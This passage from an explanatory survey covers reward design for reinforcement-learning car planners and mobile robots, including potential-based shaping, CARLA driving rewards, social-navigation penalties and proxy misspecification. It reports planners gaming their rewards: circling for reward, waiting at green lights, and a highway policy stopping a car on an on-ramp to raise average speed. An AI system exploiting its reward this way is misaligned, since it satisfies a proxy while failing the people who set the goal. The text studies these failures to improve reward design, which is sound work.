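The same reward would work just as badly for a car. Suppose the car drives at 5 metres per second and earns +1 for each metre it gets closer to a goal 200 metres away. If it drives in a circle with a radius of 10 metres, the farthest point is 20 metres farther from the goal than the nearest, so the car earns 20 on each lap, which takes 12.6 seconds.

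| What the car does | Time | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Drives straight to the goal | 40 seconds | 200 |
| Circles for 10 laps | 126 seconds | 200 |
| Circles for an hour | 1 hour | about 5,700 |
| Circles for 6 laps, then drives to the goal | 115 seconds | 320 |

Without discounting or a time limit, the total reward has no upper bound. A bonus for arriving does not solve the problem. With a bonus of 1,000, the direct trip earns 1,200, but a circling car earns more than that after about 13 minutes. With a two-minute time limit and a large enough bonus, the car reaches its destination, but only after six pointless laps, as the last row shows.

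Discounting weakens the exploit. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ten steps a second, circling forever is worth only about 16 at the start, compared with about 49 for the direct trip. Close to the goal, circling becomes the better option again because arriving ends the rewards. The last 10 metres are worth about 9, so without an arrival bonus the car earns more by circling than by finishing. A bonus of 20 would be enough to make it finish. But the designer would then be relying on the discount factor to compensate for a flaw in the reward function, and raising that factor to make the planner look further ahead could bring the circling back.

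A more direct repair is to charge 1 for each metre that the car moves away. Every lap then earns 20 and costs 20.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer chooses a function Φ (phi), called a potential, that gives a number to every state. When the car moves from state s to state s', it receives the usual reward plus

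F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The theorem states that the policies that were best under the original reward are still the best after this addition, whatever potential the designer picks.

The proof rests on what happens when the shaping rewards are added up over a trip. With the states numbered s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

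The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The same happens to +γ²Φ(s₂) and −γ²Φ(s₂), and so on down the line. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After T steps, only the two ends are left:

total shaping reward = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The total added reward doesn't depend on the route between the first and last states. If the trip never ends and Φ is bounded, γᵀ shrinks towards zero and the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the car started. Every policy therefore receives the same extra amount from a given starting state, so the ranking of policies does not change.

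Let Φ be minus the distance to the goal in metres. Without discounting, a lap that ends where it began earns Φ(s₀) − Φ(s₀) = 0, so circling no longer pays. With discounting, the individual steps can look alarming. A car parked 200 metres from the goal receives

0.99 × (−200) − (−200) = +2

at every step for doing nothing. Added up for ever with discounting, that comes to 2 ÷ 0.01 = 200. But a car that drives to the goal, where Φ is 0, also receives a total of 0 − (−200) = 200, and so does a car that circles. The shaping reward gives none of them an advantage, and the original reward for arriving decides between them.

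Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of shaping to rewards that lack this form. They also showed how to build potentials from the distance to a goal or from subgoals reached. On the route with ten junctions, Φ could be the number of junctions the car has passed correctly. A planner that chooses at random would then get its first useful feedback on about one trip in three, instead of one in 59,000.

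*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also contains a converse. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, any change not of this form may make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the task. Another kind of shaping reward can still be harmless in a particular simulator, but the designer has to show that it is.

### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem is about the best policy, which training may never find, and it doesn't guarantee faster learning. Suppose Φ is minus the straight-line distance to a goal on the far side of a river. The shaping reward draws the car to the bank opposite the goal, and the car then has to give up reward to drive round by the bridge. The best policy still uses the bridge, but an algorithm could take longer to discover this than it would without shaping. For many algorithms, a potential has exactly the same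 effect as starting the learner's estimates at Φ instead of at zero, so it acts as a first guess, possibly a wrong one, about which states are promising.

When a trip ends, the last term of the sum remains and can distort the reward. Without discounting, a car that crashes halfway along the 200-metre trip collects −100 − (−200) = +100 in shaping rewards, while a car that never moves collects 0, so the added reward favours crashing over staying parked. Setting Φ to 0 at the end of every trip fixes this, because each car then collects 200 whether it arrives, crashes or stays parked until the time limit. The step on which the car crashes still carries a shaping reward of +100, which would look like a bug to anyone inspecting that step alone.

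Potential-based shaping also preserves the faults of the original reward. If the original reward ranks crashing halfway through a route above staying parked, the shaped reward does too.

A potential also cannot enforce a driving style. Suppose a designer subtracts 0.1 from the reward per metre from the lane centre at each 0.1-second step. A car that moves out by one metre for five seconds to pass a parked van receives a total penalty of 5. A potential based on the same distance subtracts reward once when the car moves out and adds the same amount back when it returns, so without discounting the manoeuvre doesn't change the total reward. A designer who wants the car in the middle of the lane for its own sake has to include that preference in the true reward and justify it.

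These limits help explain why potential-based shaping has been uncommon in practice. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* observes that most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has used simpler shaping rewards without the guarantee, and that researchers had mainly tried potentials on grid worlds and other small problems. Shaping of any kind can also become unnecessary as algorithms improve. *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* notes that later work with newer algorithms did not use shaping on the bicycle task.

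### Hints about how to drive

Researchers in autonomous driving often use shaping, but seldom in a form that carries the guarantee. Knox and colleagues surveyed 19 papers, including the ten they examined in detail, and were confident that 13 used shaping. Two more were arguable, including one that rewarded driving in the right-hand lane, which is the law in some American states and only a custom in others. The other four, including Isele and colleagues' left-turn planner, clearly had no shaping.

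Knox and colleagues asked whether each reward measures an outcome or encourages a particular way of achieving it. Four of the 13 papers penalised distance from the lane centre. Others penalised changing lanes, steering away from straight ahead or having the turn signal on, and one rewarded overtaking. Each of these encourages behaviour that is reasonable most of the time. But a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving over when a pedestrian at the roadside behaves unpredictably, and a penalty for steering discourages going round an obstacle.

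Added rewards can also work against each other. A highway planner by Min, Kim and Huh, published in 2019, earned +0.5 for overtaking a vehicle and −0.25 for each lane change. A car that pulls out, passes and pulls back in makes two lane changes, so the penalties cancel the bonus. Passing a slower vehicle in the next lane without changing lanes earns the full 0.5. Any incentive to pull out and pass has to come from the separate reward for speed.

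Jaritz and colleagues, who trained a planner to drive in a racing game, were unusually open about the cost. One of their reward functions was

r = v(cos α − d)

where v is the speed along the track, α is the angle between the car and the track, and d is the distance from the middle of the road. When the car points straight along the track, cos α is 1. At d = 0.5, it must therefore go twice as fast to earn what it would earn in the middle. Racing drivers cut towards the inside of a bend because the wider curve lets them keep their speed, and this reward makes them pay for it. Jaritz and colleagues acknowledged that their cars did not take the best line, partly because "the car will always try to remain in the track center". They also tried a version that starts the penalty only at half the road width from the middle.

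Knox and colleagues examined eight shaped reward functions in detail and found that none of the papers stated which terms were shaping and which were the true reward. Two of the eight papers acknowledged using shaping, and only the one by Jaritz and colleagues discussed its drawbacks. Harmful shaping can go unnoticed because the planner learns faster, even though the best driving it can learn is worse than it would be without the shaping. Knox and colleagues recommend writing the true reward and the shaping reward separately and reporting the return from each, which makes it easy to spot a planner whose shaped return rises while its true return stays flat.

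Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, suggests one reason such habits are slow to form. Most research uses established benchmarks that come with a reward function, so many researchers have never had to write one.

### The planner that waited at green lights

The most common shaping design in the CARLA simulator goes further than a few hints. It compares the car with a "desired" car at every step. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde introduced this pattern in 2020 with a reward whose speed term is

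1 − |desired speed − actual speed| ÷ 40

with speeds in kilometres per hour. Two further terms subtract up to half a point each for being away from a planned path and for pointing in the wrong direction. Hand-written rules set the desired speed, using facts about traffic lights and obstacles that the simulator supplies. The planner gets detailed feedback ten times a second, so it hardly has a credit assignment problem.

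Roach, a CARLA planner from 2021, uses a similar reward and became a standard point of comparison. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (*CaRL*, 2025) retrained Roach on a newer, harder version of the simulator's tests and found that it sometimes learned to wait at green lights.

The speed term shows why. At a red light the desired speed is 0, so a stationary car earns the maximum of 1 at every step. CARLA's lights stay red for a long time and green for a short time. Suppose they are red for 30 seconds and green for 10, and the desired speed on green is 40. With the formula above, a car that never moves earns 300 of a possible 400 points per cycle from the speed term, with no skill and no risk of causing a collision. A planner early in training that drives off at the wrong speed, drifts from the path and soon crashes will earn less.

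A perfect driver would gain nothing by waiting, since driving at the desired speed also earns 1 per step. Waiting at green is therefore a local optimum, a policy that is better than any similar policy but not the best overall. Jaeger and colleagues saw it in an early model after about two million samples (steps of simulated driving), and many of their training runs eventually escaped it, though not completely. In one example, a fully trained planner slowed from 4 to 3 metres per second as it approached a green light and accelerated to 5 after passing it. Jaeger and colleagues suspect that it was trying to reach the light after it turned red. That would make sense for a planner that still crashes sometimes, because waiting at a red light earns the full reward without the danger of driving.

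Toromanoff and colleagues had a rule that would have blocked the crude form of the exploit. They ended a training trip with a penalty of 1 if the car stood still with no obstacle or red light in front of it. Papers often leave out such rules when they describe a reward.

The reward of Think2Drive, another recent CARLA planner, has the same weakness in the version that Jaeger and colleagues rebuilt from its published description. The planner earns 1 per step for correct speed while standing at a red light, and a bonus of 1 for completing the whole route. A collision at 10 metres per second brings a penalty of 11. If the reward arrives at each of the planner's ten decisions a second, just over one second at a red light offsets that penalty.

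Relying on a rule-based planner also means copying its mistakes. Roach's training ends a trip if the car strays 3.5 metres from the lane that a route-finding program has chosen. That program changes lanes at fixed places, regardless of traffic. If a vehicle is in the way, the car must stop on the open road to wait for it, but Roach often fails to stop and collides.

### One reward for covering the route

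Jaeger and colleagues replaced the comparison with a desired car by a reward for progress along the route:

r = RC × Πp − T

RC is the percentage of the route that the car completes in the current step. Πp is the product of several penalty factors, each between 0 and 1. T is a penalty on the step that ends the trip. The car can earn at most 100 points over the whole route, so it gains nothing by waiting at a light or circling. A potential also removes the incentive to circle, but this reward does so by limiting the total available.

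The penalty factors reduce the car's reward for progress when it drives badly. Driving on the pavement or on the wrong side of the road sets that reward to 0. The speeding factor falls steadily from 1 at the speed limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it. Breaking all six comfort limits halves the reward. On a 1-kilometre route, a car moving at 10 metres per second covers 0.1% of the route in a 0.1-second step and earns 0.1 points. If that speed is 4 km/h over the limit, it earns 0.05.

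If a forecast of the next second shows the car overlapping another road user, this near miss halves the car's reward for the next 500 steps, or 50 seconds. At 10 metres per second, the car covers half of the 1-kilometre route in that time and loses 25 points.

The trip ends if the car commits a serious violation: colliding, leaving the road, running a red light or stop sign, straying more than 30 metres from the route, or standing still for more than 90 seconds. The car then loses all the reward it could still have earned. T is 1 for a collision or running a red light and 0 for the other violations.

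Jaeger and colleagues wanted a reward that specifies what to do and not how to do it, but one of its factors is a familiar hint to stay near the lane centre. The factor falls from 1 at the centre to 0 on the lane marking. They report that without it, the planner still learned to drive but drove as if the road had no lanes. For nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded traffic, they loosened the factor to allow half a metre of movement without penalty, because parked cars can make the middle of the lane a poor place to drive.

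### What the simpler reward achieved

The main comparison between the two rewards used PPO, a training algorithm that collects a batch of driving data and then adjusts the policy in small steps. Each step uses a portion of the batch called a mini-batch. A larger mini-batch gives a less noisy estimate of which change would raise the return, and makes it practical to collect data from many simulators at once.

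Jaeger and colleagues measured driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed, reduced by a factor for each infraction. The test had 36 routes of one to two kilometres, each with 5 to 21 staged hazards. Each figure is an average over five training runs, followed by their standard deviation.

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
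| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With small mini-batches, the dense reward helped learning as intended, and its planners scored 13 points higher. With the larger mini-batches, their performance collapsed. On many routes they learned not to drive, which kept them on the planned path and pointing the right way but earned a poor speed reward. By the end of training they had begun to accelerate but could not yet steer. Jaeger and colleagues hypothesize that the noise in small mini-batches helps a policy get out of a local optimum, and that larger mini-batches remove this help. Testing two mini-batch sizes is not enough to establish this.

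The simpler reward allowed a much larger training run. CaRL reached a driving score of 64 with 300 million samples and mini-batches of 16,384, while the same design trained on 10 million samples scored 31. The larger run took a week on one server with eight GPUs. Roach scored 22 with its original training settings, and the rebuilt Think2Drive scored 7. CaRL hit other vehicles less than a sixth as often as Roach.

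Most of the gap between 64 and 22 can't be credited to the reward function alone, because CaRL also had 30 times as much data, better training settings and a wider view of the road. In the table above, which is the fairer test, the best result for the simple reward is only 4 points higher than the best for the dense one. The simple reward seems to have helped by letting the planner benefit from more data. Jaeger and colleagues also caution that PPO adds up rewards over long stretches of driving, which suits a reward with few local hints. They did not test Q-learning methods, which might have more trouble learning from the same reward.

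PDM-Lite, a planner with hand-written rules, still did better, with a driving score of 73. It completed every route, while CaRL averaged 82% completion, mostly because CaRL missed motorway exits or was hit by cars running red lights. PDM-Lite reads from the test software which hazard is coming and applies a rule written for that hazard, an advantage no real car could have. It drove more slowly than CaRL, averaging 12.5 km/h to CaRL's 16.4. PlanT, a planner that learned by imitating PDM-Lite, scored 62, just below CaRL.

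One of CaRL's remaining faults came from its inputs. The reward let CaRL choose its lane, but early versions followed the route-finding program's lane because it was drawn on their input map. Jaeger and colleagues stopped drawing the route except at junctions and widened the field of view at the same time. Vehicle collisions fell by about a third, but wrong turns increased and the driving score dropped by 10 points. The larger training run later made up the loss in score.

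### A crash is still worth 49 points

CaRL's reward wrongly gives a car that crashes halfway along its route a higher score than a car that stays parked. The first car earns 50 points for completing half the route and loses 1 for the collision, for a total of 49. The parked car is removed after 90 seconds with 0 points. Crashing scores higher than staying parked unless the crash happens within the first 1% of the route, or the first 10 metres of a one-kilometre route.

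Jaeger and colleagues deliberately kept the penalty T small so that policies early in training would not be punished for starting to drive. They also wanted the same drive to be optimal under both the reward and the driving score, and it is, because both reach their maximum only for a complete route without infractions. But the driving score also ranks the crash above the parked car. A car that completes half the route with a typical infraction factor of 0.65 scores about 33, while a parked car scores 0.

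Knox and colleagues suggest a way to protect planners early in training without keeping the collision penalty low permanently. The designer sets a true penalty that reflects real-world risk, starts training with a much smaller one, and raises it to the true value as the planner improves, so the shaping is gone before training ends. Jaeger and colleagues did not try this, so nobody knows whether it would have worsened their planner's performance.

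The discount factor also pushes a planner to hurry. CaRL's reward has no term for arriving sooner, because Jaeger and colleagues rely on discounting to create urgency. For a car at 10 metres per second, far from the end of a 1-kilometre route, the remaining progress is worth about 10 points with their factor of 0.99. A crash now would forfeit those points and incur a 1-point penalty. Waiting five seconds for a safe gap reduces the 10 points to about 6. Leaving aside the penalty factors, pulling out at once therefore has the higher discounted return unless the chance of a crash is above 36%. Without discounting, waiting would not reduce the return, and no crash risk would be worth taking. So besides aiding learning, the discount factor determines how much collision risk is worth taking to save time.

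The nuPlan version happens to pass the test. Its scenes last exactly 15 seconds, and a car that finished its route early had nothing more to earn or lose. Planners trained on progress alone drove aggressively and took less care to avoid collisions. Jaeger and colleagues therefore added a bonus for every step without a serious violation. This bonus makes up 60 of the 100 available points, and progress makes up the other 40. A car that stands still for the whole scene now earns 60, and one that drives well but crashes halfway earns 49.6. The margin is thin, but attempting the drive still earns more on average than standing still as long as the chance of such a crash is below 79%.

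## Rewards for mobile robots moving among obstacles and people

A robot crossing a hospital lobby has less guidance than a car. It has its goal location and sensor readings, but no lanes or traffic lights and often no map, and people walk around it in every direction. Designers of learned planners for such robots mostly choose from the same few reward terms. The robots' best-known unwanted behaviors come from one of these terms or from the balance between two of them.

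### The standard terms

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Navigate in Indoor Environments*, used a basic version. Arrival earns a fixed bonus, a collision brings a fixed penalty, and every other step earns

r = c_r × (d_before − d_now) − c_p

where d is the distance to the goal, c_r is the reward per metre gained and c_p is a small charge for time. The distance term gives the robot feedback at every step, and circling doesn't pay because moving away costs as much as moving closer earns. The time charge favours short paths.

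Many designs add penalties for turning and for coming close to people or objects. *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025), a survey, also lists penalties for exceeding a time limit and for violating social norms. The table below gives the values from three systems. *DenseCAvoid* (Sathyamoorthy, Liang and colleagues, 2020) presents a planner for dense crowds. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner that works directly from laser scans. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon, 2026) presents a reward based on personal space.

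| Term | Sathyamoorthy and colleagues | Van Der Meer and colleagues | Soualhi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | +20 | +1 | +10 |
| Collision | −20 | −0.5 with a person, −0.05 with an obstacle | −10 |
| Distance gained | 2.5 per metre | weight of 0.03 | 1 per metre |
| Turning | −0.1 × turning rate, above 0.3 radians per second | weight of 0.0075 | none |
| Closeness | −0.1 × (sensor range − distance to nearest obstacle) | −(0.2 − gap) × 0.125, for gaps under 0.2 m | −15 × rise in a discomfort score |

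The penalty for a collision equals the reward for 8 metres of progress in the first system and 10 metres in the third. Van Der Meer and colleagues penalise hitting a person ten times as heavily as hitting a wall. Their penalty for walls can be small because a separate mechanism restricts the robot's speed and turning whenever the laser scan shows an obstacle in the way.

### How much risk the arrival bonus buys

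de Moraes, Kich and colleagues (2023), in *Double Deep Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Low Dimensional Sensing Mapless Navigation*, used only three rewards: +200 for arrival, −20 for a collision and 0 for a trial that reaches 500 steps without either. Their simulated robot always drives at 0.15 metres per second and chooses only how sharply to turn, so it "idles" by wandering or by driving in circles as small as 10 centimetres in radius.

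Let p be the probability that an attempt succeeds. Ignoring discounting, heading for the goal pays better than idling when

200p − 20(1 − p) > 0

p > 20/220 = 1/11

The reward function therefore favours an attempt even if nine out of ten attempts end in a collision. But the trained robots reached every goal in the two easier test rooms, and 89% or 97% in the hardest one, depending on the algorithm. The low threshold would matter in a building where even the best available policy succeeded only one time in five, because the robot would still earn more reward by trying, despite hitting something on the other four attempts.

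Leaving out the other terms, the same calculation gives a threshold of one in two for the values used by Sathyamoorthy and colleagues and for those used by Soualhi and colleagues. For the values used by Van Der Meer and colleagues, the threshold is one in three if failure means hitting a person, and about one in 21 if it means hitting an obstacle.

Penalizing idling lowers the threshold further. *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robot Navigation in Dynamic Environments using Occupancy Values* (Akmandor, Li and colleagues, 2022) used the same penalty for running out of time as for a collision, and also penalized every step. A robot that cannot reach its goal therefore loses less by hitting something immediately than by waiting safely for the trial to end.

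### Paying a robot to keep moving

Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small car-like robot to get out of narrow dead ends, which takes a series of forward and reverse moves. Reaching the exit earns 500, a minor collision costs 100 and a crash costs 500. At every step of 0.1 seconds the robot also receives

|v| + |ω| + v cos θ

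where v is its speed in metres per second, ω (omega) is its turning rate in radians per second and θ is the angle between its heading and the goal. The last part rewards motion towards the goal. The first two reward motion of any kind, and their purpose is to stop the robot from freezing.

A robot that could turn on the spot at 1 radian per second would earn 1 per step and match the arrival bonus after 500 steps, or 50 seconds, the longest a trial can last. This robot steers like a car and can't turn on the spot, but it earns more by driving in its tightest circle. At its top speed of 1 metre per second with the wheels fully turned, it turns at about 3.6 radians per second and earns about 4.6 per step. It matches the arrival bonus in 11 seconds and would earn about 2,290 by circling for a full trial. The formula ignores the signs of v and ω, so the robot would earn the same by driving back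 and forth along a short arc, without needing room for a circle.

Discounting removes most of this advantage. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Xiong and colleagues used, circling for a whole trial is worth about 455 at the start. A robot right beside the exit would do better to take the 500 for escaping, but further away, circling can be worth more. The trained robot took 68 steps to escape on average, and if it moved at half the maximum rate of |v| + |ω| on the way, that escape would be worth only about 370. The robot also touched obstacles about five times per trial, and if each contact brought the full penalty of 100, the penalties outweighed the discounted exit reward.

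Xiong and colleagues report no circling or shuttling. Their robot escaped from 72% of unfamiliar dead ends, and they attribute its failures to turning the wrong way too early and to mazes that need many reversals. The reward is therefore flawed in theory, but the robot may not have learned to exploit the flaw during training. A fixed penalty per step would also discourage freezing, without rewarding aimless movement.

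### Stuck behind a wall

Suppose a robot is 3 metres from its goal with a wall in between, and the way round first takes it out to 6 metres. If the reward changes by 2.5 for each metre of distance to the goal, the robot loses 7.5 on the way out and gains 15 on the way back in. The full detour gives a net gain, but a robot that is still learning and backs away a little at random receives only the loss, so the distance term keeps it against the wall. Akmandor and colleagues acknowledge that the "greedy evaluations" in their reward can trap the robot in this way. They kept the reward and gave the network its previous action as an input, which they say helps it to try something different.

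Liang, Ardalan and colleagues (2026), in *GLST*, changed the distance term itself. Their planner for a four-legged robot earns progress rewards only when it gets closer to the goal than it has been before:

r = λ × max(closest distance so far − distance now, 0)

where λ (lambda) sets the size of the reward. In the example, backing away from the wall now costs nothing. The robot also earns nothing until it comes within 3 metres of the goal again, so it gets no guidance from this term for most of the detour. Moving back and forth doesn't pay, because each metre of progress counts only once.

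Liang and colleagues report that the robot still earns rewards for driving into a dead end, as long as each step brings it closer to the goal than before. It may therefore go in even when its sensor readings already suggest that the direction is poor. A time penalty reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since a reward within reach adds more to the planner's expected return than a later one that is uncertain and discounted.

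Liang and colleagues also added a penalty for returning to places the robot has already visited on the way to the current goal. In simulated mazes with five goals in a row, each 4 to 15 metres from the last, the full planner completed 79.2% of trials. Without this penalty it completed 70.7%, and the share of trials that ran out of time rose from 10.1% to 18.7%. They do not compare their progress reward with the ordinary one, so its contribution is unknown. On a real Spot robot, the full planner succeeded in 31 of 36 trials, against 27 for the best alternative, but the two planners also used different kinds of memory.

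### Weaving and freezing

The distance term hardly penalises weaving. A robot that swings up to 20 degrees either side of the direct line loses at most 6% of its progress, so small changes in what it senses can make it switch sides with little loss of reward. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues added their turning penalty to stop this. The penalty applies only above 0.3 radians per second, and the robot can't turn faster than 0.4, so it never exceeds 0.04 per step. It also penalises a steady turn at 0.35 on every step but not rapid swings between 0.3 to the left and 0.3 to the right. Liang and colleagues penalise the difference between the robot's current command and a running average of recent ones, which comes closer to measuring weaving.

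Robots freeze for the opposite reason, because in a crowd the collision penalty outweighs the reward for progress. With the values of Sathyamoorthy and colleagues, and ignoring the terms for arrival and closeness, moving a metre forward earns 2.5 and a collision costs 20. Moving that metre is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a collision by less than 12.5 percentage points. If the planner can't predict where people are about to walk, it may estimate a higher risk than that in every direction, so the robot stops. It may then stay there indefinitely if nobody makes way.

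Better information can reduce freezing without any change to the reward. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues compared planners with different inputs in a test designed to provoke freezing. With the nearest obstacle 1 to 1.5 metres away, a planner with only a depth camera froze 53% of the time. Adding a laser scanner reduced this to 33%, and adding predictions of where pedestrians would go next reduced it to 5%. When the nearest obstacle was closer than 1 metre, all three planners froze every time.

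Planners that minimise a cost as they drive also freeze. Van Der Meer and colleagues tested one that includes the predicted risk of hitting someone in its cost. Its predictions become less certain the further ahead they reach, until every path it considers appears likely to end in a collision. In simulation, this planner stayed more than half a metre from everyone for 93.5% of its path but ran out of time in 18.5% of trials. Their own learned planner kept that distance for 90.1% of its path and ran out of time in 4.0% of trials. Few people would accept so many more failed trips to keep that distance for another 3.4 percentage points of the path, though a hospital might weigh the two differently from a parcel company.

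### Turning comfort into numbers

A robot with no social term in its reward has an incentive to cut across people's paths. The distance term rewards a straight line most, and the collision penalty applies only on contact, so passing 5 centimetres in front of someone incurs no penalty.

The simplest remedy is a penalty for getting too close. Van Der Meer and colleagues use a formula that penalizes the robot 0.05 per second for staying 10 centimetres from a person, so ten seconds at that distance carries the same penalty as a collision. The penalty is zero beyond 20 centimetres, but their tests measure how often the robot stays half a metre away. This penalty therefore gives the robot no incentive to widen the gap from 20 centimetres to 50.

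Other formulas also take account of speed. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) uses, for each person nearby,

penalty = α × max(0, 1 − d/d_comfort) × (1 + v/v_comfort)

where d is the distance to the person, v is the robot's speed and α (alpha) sets the size of the penalty. At half the comfortable distance, a robot moving at the reference speed v_comfort loses twice as much as one standing still. A separate term encourages the robot to give way when a pedestrian crosses its path. *SINRL* (2025) penalises the difference between the robot's velocity and that of each person nearby, plus an extra amount for entering their personal space. This encourages a robot to move with the crowd, but it also charges a robot that stops to let someone walk past.

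Soualhi and colleagues started from the anthropologist Edward T. Hall's division of the space around a person into intimate, personal, social and public zones. They gave each zone a typical radius (0, 0.45, 1 and 2.6 metres) and a weight (0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05), and blended the zones with bell-shaped curves. One person then contributes a discomfort of about 0.41 at half a metre, 0.22 at 1 metre and 0.06 at 2 metres. The planner's score adds the contributions of everyone in view, compresses the total to keep it below 1, and averages it over the area around the robot.

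The reward is −15 times the *change* in this score from one step to the next. A robot that cuts through someone's personal space loses reward on the way in and gets it back on the way out. Without discounting, this would be a potential-based reward, which leaves the best policy unchanged. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in training, it is equivalent to a potential-based reward plus a penalty of 0.15 times the score at each step. This penalty is small compared with the reward of 1 for every metre gained. The term probably works more by guiding the robot during training than by changing which behaviour is best.

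### Comparing social rewards

Soualhi and colleagues trained two existing navigation networks, AttnGraph and MultiSoc, with four versions of the reward that differed only in the social term. They trained each combination three times and tested it in simulation with 15 moving people. These are the results for a corridor, where closest approach is an average over successful trips:

| Social term | AttnGraph, success | AttnGraph, closest approach | MultiSoc, success | MultiSoc, closest approach |
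|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0.16 m | 60% | 0.19 m |
| Distance | 67% | 0.34 m | 66% | 0.35 m |
| Relative velocity | 59% | 0.35 m | 77% | 0.61 m |
| Discomfort score | 74% | 0.67 m | 80% | 0.71 m |

The discomfort score did best with both networks, but trips took one to two seconds longer. The relative-velocity reward lowered success by 13 points with one network and raised it by 17 with the other, so a test on a single network can be badly misleading. The two rewards compared with the discomfort score kept the settings from their original papers, which may have put them at a disadvantage. Even with the best reward, at least a fifth of the corridor trips ended in a collision.

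The weight on the discomfort score had to be moderate. Raising it made the robots keep further from people, but when it was too large, they avoided narrow gaps they could have used and reached their goals less often.

A circular zone penalizes crossing in front of someone as much as passing behind them. Soualhi and colleagues therefore tried zones aligned with each person's walking direction, which many hand-built planners use. With these zones, AttnGraph spent 4.1% of its time in people's intimate zone, compared with 1.4% with circular zones. With either shape, the robots' intrusions were split almost evenly between front and back, so the robots had not learned to pass behind people. The researchers suspect that penalties that shift whenever a pedestrian turns are harder to learn from. A separate reward for giving way, like the one in *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs*,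 addresses the problem more directly.

### Checking the numbers against people's ratings

All these social measures come from simulated pedestrians, so they don't include people's opinions of the robot. In *Metrics vs Surveys*, Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025) checked such measures against human judgement. They drove a real wheeled robot among people in a laboratory, in eight situations such as passing in a corridor, crossing paths and turning a blind corner. They ran each situation three times with different controller settings. Seventy people then watched overhead animations of the 24 runs and rated how unobtrusive, friendly and smooth the robot was, and how well it avoided people in advance.

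Simple measures matched the ratings best: average distance to the nearest person, time spent in people's intimate and social zones, average speed, and time to reach the goal. "Social work", a more elaborate measure based on a physics-like model of how pedestrians repel each other, had no strong link with any of the ratings. The total amount of turning did not match how smooth people thought the robot was. This result gives little reason to think that turning penalties capture what onlookers mean by smooth, though they may still protect motors and passengers.

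Trepella and colleagues also sorted the runs into two groups, once by people's ratings and once by the numerical measures, and scored how well the groupings agreed on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was −0.04 with all eleven measures and 0.54 with the best subset. But they found that subset by trying all 2,047 combinations on only 24 runs, so some of the agreement is probably luck. The raters also watched animations, which is very different from having a robot drive towards them.

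*Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking* (Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues, 2025) used far more runs, though most were simulated. Raters were given a description of the robot's task, watched overhead videos of the runs, and scored each run from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". After quality checks, 4,402 scored runs remained. The table shows how some common measures correlated with the scores on runs set aside for testing. Linear correlation measures how closely the relationship between the two fits a straight line, while rank correlation measures only how similarly they order the runs.

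| Measure | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Collisions with people | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| Smallest distance to a person | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Share of time within 0.4 m of a person | −0.32 | −0.42 |
| Share of time within 0.8 m of a person | −0.18 | −0.25 |
| Total turning | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Score learned from the ratings | 0.80 | 0.68 |

Smallest distance has a moderate rank correlation with the scores but almost no linear correlation, probably because an extra 20 centimetres matters a great deal when the robot is close and hardly at all when it is 3 metres away. This supports penalties that fade with distance over the closeness term of Sathyamoorthy and colleagues, which adds the same penalty for each metre lost, out to the limit of the sensor. Total turning was again almost useless for predicting the scores.

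No single measure performed nearly as well as the learned score, which comes from a neural network trained on the ratings. Unlike a fixed penalty for closeness, the network also adjusts its scoring to the task. For a robot fetching a fire extinguisher, it scores the slowest runs close to zero but does not heavily penalize passing near people. For a robot carrying samples of a deadly virus, it gives lower scores for moving fast or passing close to people.

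The learned score reflects the opinions of a small and fairly uniform group of raters. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues kept 22 of their 49 participants. They dropped most of the others for incomplete or inconsistent answers, but removed six because their opinions differed too much from the average. Some of those six may have been careless, and others may prefer more or less space than most people do. The researchers suggest using the score as a training reward but have not yet trained a robot with it.

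## Why a proxy that tracks the goal can fail under optimisation

The score that Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues learned from ratings agrees well with people's opinions of the collected runs. A robot trained to maximise that score might move in ways that none of those runs contain, and the score may not match people's opinions of those movements. Most proxy rewards carry this risk. Designers choose them because they track the goal in ordinary driving, but training favours whatever driving scores highest, which may be unlike ordinary driving.

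### The car that stopped merging

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) demonstrates the problem on a simulated highway with an on-ramp. Most of the cars follow a standard model of human driving, going as fast as they can and slowing down when they get too close to the car in front. A learned policy sets the acceleration of the rest, based on the positions and speeds of those cars and of the cars directly ahead and behind. The goal is mainly to keep commutes short, and the proxy reward is the average speed of all the cars.

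Small networks learned to merge the car onto the highway, which slowed traffic there a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed, because far more cars were on the highway than on the ramp, but the people in the stopped car never reached their destination.

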